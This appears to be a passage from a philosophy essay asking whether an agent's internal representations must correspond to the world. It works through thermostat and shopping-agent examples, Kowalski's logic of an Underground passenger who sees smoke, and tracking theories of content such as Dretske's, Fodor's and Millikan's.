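# Must an agent's internal representations correspond to the world? Beliefs that track reality and constructs that only organise thought

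## What it means for a thought to match the world

A mental representation is an internal state of an agent that stands for something, usually outside the agent, and guides behaviour by standing for it. On this account, a driver brakes for a cyclist because something in the driver's head stands for the cyclist. Cognitive scientists explain a good deal of human and animal behaviour this way, and engineers describe robots and programs in the same terms. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who compared perception to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking the gold. In 1874 the Austrian psychologist Franz Brentano made "direction toward an object" the mark of the mental. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, treats much of the recent debate as an attempt to replace the wax metaphor with a literal account of what passes from the object to the state that represents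 it, and how.

Not every thought looks like an imprint of the world, though. A passenger who sees smoke in an Underground carriage may think "there is a fire" and then "this is an emergency". The fire is in the carriage, but the emergency is harder to point to. The thought of an emergency may only connect the thought of the fire to other thoughts, about alarms, drivers and exits. An organisational construct is an internal item that connects other thoughts but has no counterpart of its own in the world. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how many of an agent's internal states could be like that and how many must correspond to something outside the agent.

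### What an agent does with its internal states

An agent is anything that acts in an environment. artint.info's *Agents and Environments*, a chapter of an online artificial intelligence textbook, lists a person, a worm, a lamp, a program that buys and sells, and a corporation among its examples. It divides an agent into a body and a controller. Sensors in the body turn light, sound or bumps into percepts, which go to the controller. The controller sends back commands, which the body turns into actions. An agent's observations and actions make up its interface with the world.

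One of the textbook's running examples is a program that keeps a household in toilet paper. Each day it receives two percepts, the price and the number of rolls in stock, and it issues one command, the number of rolls to order. It orders four dozen if there are fewer than five dozen in stock and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. It orders one dozen if there are fewer than a dozen left. Otherwise it orders nothing. (A command is not yet an action: the program may order twelve rolls and get none, because the shop has run out.)

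The rule mentions the last 20 days, and the program cannot go back and look at them. It has today's percepts and whatever it has stored. The textbook calls this store the belief state, and two functions then describe the whole controller. With *s* for the belief state, *p* for the percept and *c* for the command:

*next s* = remember(*s*, *p*)

*c* = command(*s*, *p*)

The agent observes, updates its belief state, acts, and repeats the cycle. "Belief" has a broad meaning here. A belief state may hold a model of the surroundings, a list of goals, or an estimate of how good each action would be. It may also hold just a program counter, a number that records how far the agent has got in a fixed list of instructions. Such a number guides behaviour but contains no information about the room the agent is in. Kowalski (2011), in *Maintenance goals as the driving force of life*, finds the same cycle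 of observing, thinking, deciding and acting in a train passenger, a wood louse and a heating thermostat, and adds that in some agents the "thinking" may be little more than stimulus and response, with no representation of the world.

### The state and what it stands for

The word "representation" can refer to a vehicle or to its content. The vehicle is the physical state, such as a pattern of firing in some neurons, a voltage, or ink on paper. The content is what that state stands for. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses an adding machine to separate them. Two physical states of the machine cause a third. If one maps the first two to the numbers 2 and 3, the same mapping takes the third to 5, and under that mapping the machine adds. The vehicles do all the causal work, and the numbers come from the interpretation. A state with content also has what Egan calls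 a satisfaction condition, the condition under which it represents accurately.

A representation must be about something, and it must also be used. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, illustrates this with a compass. The needle carries information about magnetic north because its position depends on where north lies, but it works as a representation because someone reads it to find the way. The number of rings in a tree likewise varies with the tree's age, but as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them. The definition above therefore includes a second condition, that a representation guides behaviour *by* standing for something.

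Nearly everyone accepts the further condition that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. Ramsey remarks that if someone offered a technical notion of representation that did not allow for misrepresentation, we would conclude that the states in question had some other function.

### Three kinds of match, in a thermostat

"Match" and "correspondence" cover at least three relations. A thermostat is simple enough to show all of them. The one in artint.info's *Agent Design Space* has two internal states (off and heating), and its environment has three (cold, comfortable and hot). There is a rule for each of the six combinations.

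| Internal state now | Room is cold | Room is comfortable | Room is hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | go to heating | stay in off | stay in off |
| heating | stay in heating | stay in heating | go to off |

**Covariation** is the simplest of the three relations. Once the device has updated, it is always in heating when the room is cold and always in off when the room is hot. In a comfortable room it can be in either state, depending on the earlier temperature, so the relation is loose but real. Suppose the room is cold a quarter of the time and the device is in heating half of the time. Finding the device in heating raises the probability that the room is cold from one quarter to one half. A mismatch in this sense occurs when the pattern breaks down. If the sensor jams and the heater comes on regardless of temperature, the internal state no longer indicates anything about the temperature.

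Covariation can explain a good deal about how a system behaves. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) describes a toy vehicle that travels along a line to a power source. One component varies with the vehicle's position, another with the position of the source, and a third with the difference between them. A fourth sets the speed according to that difference. If the vehicle is at 3 and the source is at 10, the third component registers 7. If the position component then sticks at 3, the difference stays at 7 however far the vehicle moves, so the vehicle drives past the source.

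Covariation alone can't explain how a particular state could be false. Martínez shows why with a deliberately crude theory, on which a state stands for whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp cause the same state in an observer. On this theory, the state must mean "red wall, or white wall lit red", so it is right both times and could never be wrong. The state of a jammed thermostat correlates poorly with the room's temperature, but we need something more than correlation to say that it was mistaken on a particular evening.

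**Shared structure** is the way a map matches a town. A printed map does not vary with anything once it leaves the press. It matches because relations among the marks mirror relations among the places. Shea gives the exact condition. There is a structural correspondence between a relation *V* on some vehicles and a relation *H* on some things in the world if there is a function *f* that maps the vehicles onto the things, such that

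*V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) holds exactly when *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)) holds.

On a map, *V* might be "within 5 centimetres of" and *H* "within 5 kilometres of". The thermostat does badly by this standard because it has two vehicles, and no function maps two vehicles onto three temperatures. A warming room passes from cold through comfortable to hot, but the device has no middle state. If a pointer with three positions, low, middle and high, replaced the switch, the order of the positions could mirror the order of the temperatures. A mismatch would then be a scrambled order, for example with the middle position standing for hot. A well-known difficulty with this sense of the word is that the definition requires so little that some such match is nearly always available.

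**Reference and truth** is the sense closest to ordinary talk about beliefs. Suppose someone reads the state "heating" as the claim that the room is cold. That claim refers to a particular room, and it may be true one evening and false the next. A claim can fail to match the world by being false or by having nothing to refer to, as with beliefs about tree spirits.

As the room warms from cold to comfortable, the thermostat stays in its "heating" state, because its rule requires it to. If "heating" means that the room is cold, a thermostat that is working properly holds a false belief for that whole stretch. If it means that the room is not yet hot, the belief is true throughout. If it means "keep the heater on", it is neither true nor false. The wiring and the correlations are the same in all three cases, so the table above doesn't settle which reading is right.

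The American philosopher Charles Peirce sorted signs along similar lines. In Ramsey's summary, Peirce's indices depend on their objects by cause or law, as tree rings do; his icons resemble their objects in structure; and his symbols, such as written words, are linked to their objects by convention. Symbols fit internal states only loosely, because no convention sets what a state inside a thermostat or a brain stands for.

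### False beliefs, idealisations, goals and constructs

An internal state can fail to match the world without being false. The household program can hold four different things that someone might hastily describe as "not corresponding to reality".

Suppose the program's store records thirty rolls in the cupboard, but a flatmate has taken twenty. The record is a **false belief** because it is meant to represent how many rolls there are, and it is wrong. Whether a belief is true doesn't settle whether acting on it will succeed. Shea points out that an organism can misrepresent its situation and succeed by luck, or represent everything correctly and fail because conditions are unfavourable. For example, a program that undercounts the rolls and orders too many may happen to have enough when guests arrive.

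The average price is different. To keep an exact 20-day average, the program must store twenty prices. Each day it adds one twentieth of the difference between the new price and the oldest one. artint.info offers a cheaper method, which stores a single number and lets the average itself stand in for the oldest price:

*new average* = *average* + (*new price* − *average*) / 20

Suppose the average is $2.00, today's price is $1.60 and the price twenty days ago was $2.40. The exact method gives $1.96 and the approximate one gives $1.98. The approximate figure isn't the average of any particular set of prices, and it gives more weight to recent ones. But $1.60 is under 90% of either figure, so the agent places the same order. The approximate figure is an **idealisation**, a description that is inaccurate in a way that doesn't matter for its use. It differs from a false belief in what the agent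 relies on it for. Someone who took $1.98 for the exact average would be mistaken. Leaving out detail is different because the description can still be true. "Cold", for example, is true of a room at 8 degrees and of one at 12.

The instruction to reorder when fewer than a dozen rolls remain is a **goal or procedure** and does not describe anything. In *Computational Logic and Human Thinking* (2010), Kowalski, a computer scientist who works on logic as a model of thought, makes the usual distinction between beliefs, which concern the world as it is, and goals, which concern the world as the agent would like it to be. Shea calls the two kinds of content descriptive and directive. An agent corrects a wrong count by changing the count, but if the cupboard is empty, it satisfies the goal of a full cupboard by filling the cupboard. A directive can still go wrong, as Martínez puts it, by being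 a command that should not be obeyed.

Some states both describe the world and direct action. Philosophers call them pushmi-pullyu representations, Ruth Millikan's term. The thermostat's "heating" state may well be one, since it can be read as a report on the room and as an order to the heater. An agent can also have goals that none of its internal states represent. A thermostat keeps a room pleasant, and its designer knows that this is what it prefers, but the thermostat itself arguably does not, as artint.info's *Agents Situated in Environments* observes.

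The program could also have an internal flag called "bargain", which goes up when the price drops below 90% of the average. When the flag is up and stocks are under five dozen, the program orders four dozen rolls. The shop contains rolls and prices, but no bargain in addition to them. The flag is an **organisational construct**, like "emergency" for the passenger who smells smoke. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Thinking* (Kowalski, 2011) counts some internal clauses (sentences of the form "conclusion if conditions") as mental constructs of this kind, which need not represent states of affairs. The natural complaint about a construct is that it links the wrong things, as the flag would if it went up for discounts too small to bother with.

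One could fairly object that "bargain" does correspond to a fact, though a complicated one, that today's price is below nine tenths of the recent average. On that view, the flag is true when the price is that low and false when it isn't, so it counts as a belief. The boundary between a construct and a belief about something complicated is less firm than the boundary between a belief and a goal, and much of the disagreement is about where to draw the first boundary.

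### Three questions and four views

A simple agent in predictable surroundings may not need any internal state that matches the world, because it can act by following a fixed list of instructions. It is less clear whether this holds for an agent that has to cope with surprises.

Someone can hold that a competent agent needs an accurate map of the world and still allow it any number of constructs that help it use the map without themselves matching the world. Whether an agent's representations must match the world also depends on what counts as a representation. Ramsey complains that in much of cognitive science the word has come to mean little more than an inner state that causes something. If that is all it means, every working part of an agent is a representation, and the question loses its interest.

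The match might be a fact about the agent or about whoever describes it. Saying that a rock believes it ought to sit still fits the rock's behaviour, but we learn nothing from it. Other cases are harder to dismiss. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. Egan thinks the vehicles in a brain are real but regards their everyday content as a gloss that theorists add to help explain the system. Shea instead looks for relations between the vehicles and the world that explain how the system manages its tasks and that hold whether or not a theorist describes them.

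These questions are partly independent, and the main views disagree about different ones. One view is that only an agent's interface with the world, its observations and actions, has to match the world, and the states in between can take any form that connects the two well. A second is that internal states get their meaning by tracking the world, which means varying with conditions the agent relies on. A third is that a representation can be more useful because it misdescribes the world. A fourth is that attributing beliefs to an agent is a way of making sense of its behaviour, and that each belief need not correspond to a separate internal state.

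## The view that only observations and actions must match the world

Robert Kowalski has argued that an agent's thoughts have to match the world only at its interface, where observations come in and actions go out. In his 2011 talk, he said that some of the clauses inside an agent correspond directly to reality, while others are constructs that "help to organise the agent's thoughts". Neither these constructs nor the links between clauses need to match anything in the world. He added that it can be difficult or impossible to put private thoughts into public words, so presumably many constructs have no name in any language. "Emergency" is a convenient example of a construct because English has a word for it.

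The view still allows beliefs to be true or false. Kowalski treats the agent's mind as a collection of sentences in a private logical language, and the collection has to fit what the agent observes and does. A sentence that comes between observation and action can contribute to that fit without itself corresponding to anything in the world.

### From smoke to the alarm button

Kowalski's standard example is the passenger who sees smoke on the Underground. In the talk, the passenger has one goal:

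*If there is an emergency, I deal with it myself, get help or escape.*

The passenger also has five beliefs:

- If there is a fire, it produces smoke.
- If there is a fire, it is an emergency.
- I get help if there is an emergency, I am on a train and I alert the driver.
- I am on a train.
- I alert the driver if I press the alarm button.

The passenger sees smoke. None of the beliefs permits a deduction from smoke to fire, because the first one goes from fire to smoke. The passenger therefore has to suppose that there is a fire, the only available explanation for the smoke. Logicians call this step abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The passenger then reasons forwards from the fire, from the condition of a clause to its conclusion, and concludes that there is an emergency.

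The emergency triggers the goal, which now requires one of three responses. Suppose the passenger chooses to get help. Backward reasoning, from a conclusion to its conditions, reduces getting help to alerting the driver, since the other two conditions already hold. It then reduces alerting the driver to pressing the alarm button, which the passenger can do directly.

Kowalski also describes the whole task in one line. With *B* for the agent's beliefs, *G* for its goals and *O* for its observations, the agent must find a set Δ of assumptions and actions such that

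*G* ∪ *O* is true in the minimal model of *B* ∪ Δ.

Here Δ contains two items, "there is a fire" and "I press the alarm button". An atom is a statement without "if", "and", "or" or "not". A model, in the sense Kowalski prefers, is a set of atoms that makes all the beliefs true when the atoms in the set count as true and all others as false. The minimal model is the smallest such set. To build it, one starts with the known facts and the assumptions, then repeatedly adds the conclusion of every clause whose conditions are already in the set, until there is nothing new to add. The passenger's minimal model has seven atoms.

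| Atom | How it enters the model | Relation to the interface |
|---|---|---|
| There is smoke | follows from the fire | observed |
| There is a fire | assumed, to explain the smoke | inferred, but observable |
| There is an emergency | follows from the fire | merely defined |
| I am on a train | already believed | observable |
| I press the alarm button | chosen | acted on |
| I alert the driver | follows from pressing the button | defined by way of an action |
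| I get help | follows from the emergency, the train and the alert | defined, though the passenger may later see help arrive |

The restriction to the smallest set keeps out facts that nothing supports. The passenger's beliefs would still be true if the set contained "I escape", but no belief or assumption leads to that fact. In *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, Kowalski makes the same point with the clauses "0 is even" and "*X* + 2 is even if *X* is even". In their minimal model the even numbers are 0, 2, 4 and so on, so "3 is not even" is true. Yet that statement does not follow logically from the clauses, because both would still be true if every number were even. An atom, however, follows logically from clauses like these exactly when it belongs to their minimal model.

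A passenger who goes through this reasoning often enough can take a short cut. Kowalski borrows the word "compiling" from programming, where it means translating a program into a lower-level form that runs faster. Combining the goal with the second belief gives:

*If there is a fire, I deal with it myself, get help or escape.*

Replacing "get help" by what it takes to get help on a train gives:

*If there is a fire and I am on a train, I deal with it myself, press the alarm button or escape.*

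The rule in the talk goes a step further. In slightly shortened form, it is:

*If there is a fire on my train and I cannot deal with it myself, I press the alarm button.*

The last step turns the first option into a condition and drops escape, so the rule includes a decision as well as an inference. The term "emergency" no longer appears in it. (Logicians have general results about when one can eliminate a defined term.) A passenger who follows this rule responds to fires the same way as one who has reasoned through the whole chain and decided to call for help.

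One agent can have both forms. Kowalski compares them with the two levels of thinking that the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick describe, a quick one that proposes answers and a slower one that checks them. The long form is easier to correct. Kowalski (2006) points out in *The Logical Way to Be Artificially Intelligent* that programmers generally correct a compiled program by changing the high-level version and compiling it again. If the Underground replaced its alarm buttons with intercoms, a passenger with the full chain would have to change only the belief about how to alert the driver, while one with only compiled rules would have to find every rule that ends at the button.

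### Links matter and names do not

Kowalski represents the agent's goals and beliefs as a connection graph, which he developed in the 1970s to make automated reasoning more efficient. The graph consists of clauses, with links that join a condition of one clause to the matching conclusion of another. In the book, he draws part of a passenger's graph before and after the passenger reads the emergency notice in the carriage. Before the passenger reads it, that part contains the goal of dealing with emergencies appropriately and six beliefs. Three concern ways to deal with an emergency (getting help, confronting it and running away), two concern ways to get help (alerting the driver and enlisting other passengers), and the last is that shouting alerts the driver.

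The notice adds four beliefs: that pressing the alarm signal button also alerts the driver, that an alerted driver stops at once if any part of the train is in a station, that the driver otherwise stops at the next station, and that improper use of the button carries a £50 penalty. The first is useful to the passenger because it connects to a belief already in the graph, that alerting the driver is a way of getting help.

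Reasoning consists of activating links. Each activation applies a rule called resolution, which in its simplest form works like this:

from "*A* if *D*" and "*C* if *A* and *B*", derive "*C* if *D* and *B*".

The middle term *A* drops out, as "emergency" did above. The new clause inherits the remaining links of its two parents, and the procedure deletes the link it has just used. If that leaves a condition or conclusion with no links, the procedure can delete the clause that contains it. It can therefore remove a construct that no longer connects anything. Links can also carry weights that record how often they have contributed to a successful outcome, and observations and goals can send activation along them in proportion to those weights. Kowalski thinks this makes the graph a kind of connectionist model of the mind, in which thinking is activity spreading through a network.

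Much of his position rests on his next remark, that "the names of predicates and their arguments do not matter". (A predicate is the part of an atom that expresses a property or relation.) He thinks the predicates' connections matter, both within the graph and to the world outside it. He illustrates this with a graph that has strings such as "##!!" in place of words. A passenger whose internal word for an emergency was "##!!" would press the same button. So would a passenger with a nonsense word for smoke, provided that the eyes and brain still produced it when there was smoke.

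The book gives the sentence "John is amazing if John can fly" as another example of how little a name determines its meaning. If "John" denotes Kowalski's cat, "amazing" the property of being lazy, and "can fly" the property of sleeping all day, the sentence means that the cat is lazy if it sleeps all day, which is true.

The passenger's "smoke" atom has to covary with smoke, or the rest of the graph will receive bad information. The "emergency" atom connects only to other clauses. If those clauses work correctly, it will covary with something, but only through them.

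Kowalski regards connection graphs as a concrete version of the "web of belief" described by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In Quine's picture, beliefs connect to experience only at the edge of the web, through observational sentences. When experience contradicts a prediction, a person can restore consistency by revising any belief that helped to produce the prediction, including a very theoretical one. A train passenger who infers a fire and then finds a smoke machine might give up the hypothesis of a fire, the belief that only fires make smoke on trains, or even trust in what he has just seen. Kowalski adds that in practice the links in a connection graph cluster into fairly self-contained domains, like the modules of a program. His graphs also contain goals, which lead to actions, so they connect to the world through actions as well as observations.

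### How an emergency comes to be true

If "there is an emergency" has no counterpart of its own, it is not obvious what could make it true. Kowalski has given two answers. Model theory, the usual approach in logic, treats truth as a relation between sentences and a structure of individuals and their relations, which serves as an idealised picture of reality. In *Logic without Model Theory* (1995), Kowalski rejected this as an account of how language relates to experience. He proposed that truth is a relation between the sentences in an agent's knowledge base and the observational sentences that record its inputs.

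In his example, the agent records smoke coming from a kitchen. It also believes that any smoke results from an earlier ignition, and that a fire soon follows an ignition. It concludes that there is, or soon will be, a fire in the kitchen. If the agent later records a fire there, the recorded sentence matches the derived one, and the derived one counts as true. A record of a smoke machine would probably refute the derived sentence. The agent compares sentences only with other sentences throughout.

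Each new input leads to one of four outcomes, as far as the agent can work them out before the next input arrives:

- The input already follows from the agent's beliefs. Nothing needs to change, though the beliefs that imply the input gain support.
- The input, together with some of the beliefs, implies others. Those others are now redundant, and the input can replace them.
- The input contradicts the beliefs. The agent must revise something, and in some settings it simply ignores the input.
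- None of these holds. The agent adds the input or, often better, a hypothesis that explains it.

This account works well for fire but has trouble with emergencies. An atom counts as true if it matches some past or future observation. If the passenger only observes things like smoke and flames, no observation will match "there is an emergency". Kowalski also considers an idealised case where the record of observations is complete, and there he treats "not *P*" as true whenever *P* is absent from the record. By that rule, "there is no emergency" would be true during every fire. Counting emergencies as observable would avoid this problem, but it would mean giving up the idea that an emergency is a construct. The paper does treat every predicate as observable when it defines logical consequence.

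In the book, Kowalski recalls arguing against conventional model theory in 1995, but says he is now convinced that semantics is "best understood in terms of truth in minimal models". Part of his case comes from arithmetic. Four clauses are enough to define addition and multiplication, and their minimal model is ordinary arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent set of axioms that one could actually construct implies every truth of arithmetic. Truth in arithmetic must therefore be something other than following from such axioms, and it can be understood as truth in the minimal model.

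The change is smaller than it sounds, because a minimal model of this sort is still a set of sentences, and the 1995 paper already used such sets. The 1995 paper used the record of inputs to determine what is true, whereas the book uses everything that follows from the agent's beliefs and assumptions. For the passenger, that includes "there is an emergency", so the emergency is as true in the passenger's minimal model as the smoke is.

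In this way the definition of truth projects a construct onto the world. (The 1995 paper uses the word "projected" for the individuals and relations that come with a language's vocabulary.) The passenger has a clause that concludes "there is an emergency". The minimal model contains whatever the clauses yield, and an atom is true if it is in the model. So the world as the passenger conceives of it contains emergencies, although the passenger has never observed one. In the talk, Kowalski accepts that the agent's world is "largely its own creation". The agent may be able to control its beliefs, goals, actions and assumptions, but not its observations. Kowalski (2015) later described the agent's task as making its goals true "in the world as seen through its beliefs".

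That wording is somewhat worrying. "I get help" enters the passenger's model as soon as the passenger presses the button, because it follows directly from the passenger's beliefs. The goal is then true in the model even if the alarm is broken. The passenger will discover the fault only through later observations, such as that nobody comes.

A similar difficulty arises with explanations. If the passenger also believes that there is smoke if there is a smoke machine, the passenger can explain the smoke by assuming a smoke machine. This assumption doesn't imply an emergency, and a goal about what to do in an emergency is automatically true when there isn't one. By the bare definition, assuming a smoke machine and staying put is as good a solution as assuming a fire and pressing the button, and it takes less effort.

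Kowalski answers that the agent must look for the best Δ it can find with its available time and computing power. It should judge actions by the expected value of their consequences, and explanations by their probability and by how many observations they explain. This seems right, but it requires more than observations and actions that match the world. The passenger also needs an accurate estimate of how often smoke on trains comes from fires, which is neither an observation nor an action. A defender of the view could reply that the estimate only has to agree with the long-run record of observations, but even then an internal belief would have to match something quite specific.

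### Whether fire is a construct too

The talk makes fire seem more real than an emergency, but an earlier version of the example, in the 2006 paper, does not. The passenger in that version believes that there is a fire if there are flames or smoke, and that there is an emergency if there is a fire, if one person attacks another, if someone becomes seriously ill, or if there is an accident. Kowalski lists flames, smoke, attacks, illness and accidents as the predicates that connect to observations, but not fire. "Fire" is a defined term, just as "emergency" is, and compiling can remove it just as easily, leaving a rule to press the button if there is smoke.

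In a footnote, Kowalski explains that these rules about fire are the causal rules reversed. Fires cause smoke, so the causal rule is that there is smoke if there is a fire, and using it to infer fire from smoke requires abduction. The reversed rule, that there is a fire if there is smoke, allows the same inference by deduction, which is more efficient. The choice between the two rules also determines whether fire is a construct.

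If the passenger keeps the causal rule, fire is the only explanation for the smoke, and removing "emergency" from the passenger's beliefs leaves that explanation intact. Kowalski's formal system reflects this difference by letting an agent assume only atoms whose predicates no clause defines. The passenger can therefore assume a fire but can only derive an emergency. The passenger could also observe a fire directly, for example by looking into the next carriage.

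I would not put much weight on observability, however, because it depends on the agent's perceptual system.

 

The passenger in the 2006 paper undergoes "a combination of sensations" that the mind interprets as an observation of smoke. A different perceptual system might produce an observation of fire straight away, and an experienced guard might glance down the carriage and see an emergency. For the guard, "there is an emergency" would be an observation, so on Kowalski's view it would have to match the world. Using explanation to decide what must match the world gives a more stable boundary, but it also includes events the agent never observes, such as the ignition in the kitchen, which was over before anyone noticed the smoke. Counting the ignition as a real event because it explains the smoke goes beyond the interface of observations and actions.

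### A fire in a simulator

Imagine two passengers with the same goals and beliefs. One is on a burning train, and the other is in a simulator that supplies the same inputs and responds the same way to every action. Both conclude there is a fire, and both press the button. Most people would say that only the first passenger is right.

In his 1995 account, Kowalski calls it "both unnecessary and unhelpful" to inquire into the source of an agent's inputs, since for all the agent can tell, the source might be some form of virtual reality. He likewise treats hallucination as a lack of coherence among the inputs themselves.

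Real simulators are rarely that good. The smoke may have no smell, or the carriage door may open onto a car park. The passenger's conclusions then clash with new inputs, so the belief in a fire can be counted as false on the 1995 account. The account also distinguishes a good world model from a mere record of the past, because an agent's conclusions must match future observations too. But it cannot rank two models that would agree on every observation, whatever the agent did.

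The book leans further towards realism. Kowalski writes in it that the only interpretation that really matters is the Real World, although he describes the interface as "as close as the agent needs to get" to it. If truth depends on the Real World, the passenger in the simulator has a false belief and no means of discovering it. That may be good enough for the passenger, who has to act on the inputs either way. An engineer in the control room can see both the projector and the passenger looking at the smoke. To say that the passenger is thinking about a fire and not about a projector, the engineer needs some relation between the thought and fires that the inputs do not supply.

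## The view that internal states get their meaning by tracking the world

A passenger in a simulator may mistake a projected fire for a real one. According to many tracking theories, the passenger's thought is about fires and not projectors because of the passenger's past. While the passenger was growing up, the internal state that now carries the thought of fire varied with real fires, and the passenger relied on it to avoid them. If that history gives the state its meaning, the passenger in the simulator has a false belief about a fire. Tracking theories differ on which relation to the world matters and on how an agent comes to be wrong.

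### Why success suggests a match

The best argument for tracking starts with cases where someone's action fails. Shea gives the example of a man who misses his train because he thinks the time is earlier than it is. If his belief is fifteen minutes out, he reaches the platform about fifteen minutes after the train has left. We could predict every step he took from a complete description of his brain, but that description wouldn't include the train. To explain why he missed it, we have to compare his belief with the actual time. When he does catch the train, the accuracy of his belief also helps explain his success.

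The philosopher Frank Ramsey built a theory of belief on this link in 1927. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) quotes his example of a chicken that treats certain caterpillars as poisonous. The chicken's behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that this is what makes the behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, and that the belief is true if they are. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs, in a theory now known as success semantics. A belief combines with a desire to cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire, whichever desire it is.

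One difficulty is that actions depend on several beliefs at once. Someone who goes to fetch cookies believes that they are in the cupboard, that the cupboard is in the kitchen, and so on. The usual reply is to treat the beliefs as unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. One action is guaranteed to succeed if beliefs 1, 2 and 3 are true, another if 1, 4 and 5 are true, and a third if 1, 6 and 7 are true. With enough actions, we can work out what belief 1 contributes to all of them.

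But if the cupboard is locked, the action fails even though all the person's beliefs about cookies and kitchens are true. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way, and that here this belief is false. Nanay thinks this answer fails however one defines the extra belief. If it is whatever a person needs to believe in order to act, it may be only that the action has a chance of succeeding, which can be true even when the action fails. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition. He therefore keeps the theory only for the simple states that directly guide movement. This is close to Frank Ramsey's own position, since Ramsey excluded beliefs that people express in words. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* defends the principle for beliefs, arguing that it doesn't overburden them once properly understood. In *Still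 Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that the revised versions of the principle don't solve its problems.

Another worry is that this kind of theory is circular, because, as *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* points out, it explains the truth of a belief by the success of actions rather than explaining success by truth. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that such theories tie content too closely to success for content to explain success, though *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that good explanations of success require this tie. Part of the worry goes away if past successes determine what a state means and its truth today explains today's success. Whether the man catches this morning's train then doesn't affect what his belief about the time means.

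### What the frog snaps at

A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. In a pond, many of these are flies, so the frog eats, but it will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. In both cases, some state of its visual system, *S*, triggers the snap. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if *S* means "fly" or "food", but correct if *S* means "small dark moving thing", even though it gets no food.

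The crude causal theory that failed for the red and white walls implies that *S* means "fly or pellet", so the frog can never be wrong. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because anything that would have counted as a mistake becomes another item in a list joined by "or". The problem also arises when no one makes a mistake. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs, but nobody supposes that the thought of a dog means "dog or question about Fido".

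Fred Dretske started from information, a strict form of covariation. *S* indicates a fly if, given normal background conditions,

*P*(there is a fly | *S* occurs) = 1.

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring it. If squirrels start ringing doorbells, it no longer does. A state can't indicate something false, so indication alone doesn't allow for error. Dretske therefore added that a state *represents* what it has the function of indicating, which is what evolution or learning recruited it to indicate. Because a state can fail to perform its function, it can misrepresent the world.

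The function is harder to identify. Dretske's example was bacteria containing tiny magnets that steer them down towards mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Similarly, *S* might have the function of indicating flies, specks, or just a pattern of light on the retina. Dretske replied that a creature that can always learn new ways of detecting the same thing isn't tied to any fixed list of nearer signals, but that would not help a frog born with its fly-catching reflex. The demand for certainty is also a problem, because if a single drifting seed had set off *S* while evolution was shaping the frog, *S* would not have indicated flies in that pond at all.

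Fodor's solution was to ask which causes depend on which. On his theory, *S* means "fly" if it is a law that flies cause *S*, and anything else that causes *S* does so only because flies do. The dependence must run in one direction and hold at a given time, regardless of how the frog learned. This works well for a person who mistakes a fox for a dog, since foxes set off the thought of a dog only because dogs do, but it works less well for the frog. If every fly turned white, flies would stop setting off *S* but pellets would not. If dark specks stopped setting off *S*, so would both flies and pellets. The more basic law therefore concerns specks. But thick fog could break the link between specks and *S* without breaking the link between the retinal pattern and *S*, so by the same test *S* seems to mean the pattern on the retina.

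In Ruth Millikan's theory, what *S* means depends on the system that uses it, its "consumer", which here is the system that catches prey. In the past, the consumer's use of *S* sometimes helped frogs survive and pass the system on, which required food to be where the frog snapped. *S* therefore means "frog food", and producing it in response to the pellet is an error. *S* need not be reliable, provided that food was there often enough.

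Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show what is odd about Millikan's theory. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf here", and no kimu ever represents red. Yet a kimu would run towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that Millikan accepts this result and asks how a tortoise could otherwise think of something as food, given that nobody can see nutritional value.

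Karen Neander instead bases the meaning of *S* on what natural selection favoured the visual system for responding to. No frog's eye has ever responded to nutrients, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had. So *S* means something like "small, dark and moving". The frog is right about the pellet, but a frog with a damaged thalamus may attack an experimenter's hand or its own leg, and is then wrong. Neander answers the problem of the retina by arguing that the visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to specks, not the other way round.

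Fodor objected to all such appeals to evolution. If flies and moving specks always went together in the frog's pond, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, so selection could not have favoured one over the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This is a good answer to Fodor, but it doesn't settle what *S* means, because detecting specks helped frogs swallow food, and both contributed to their survival. Some philosophers, including David Papineau, accept that the content of such a simple state is indeterminate. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing.

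Each reading also weakens the argument from success at a different point. If *S* means "food", its truth explains why the frog eats but not why it snaps, since it would have snapped at a pellet too. If *S* means "small, dark and moving", it fits what the frog's eye can detect, but *S* could be true every time and the frog could still starve. The frog's success then also depends on specks in ponds often being food, which no state of the frog need represent.

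### Maps that an agent uses

*S* is either on or off, so it has little structure that could match anything. A rat's hippocampus has something more like a map. Certain cells each fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. The rat uses these connections to work out routes. If two cells fired together although a wall separated their places, the rat might head straight for the wall.

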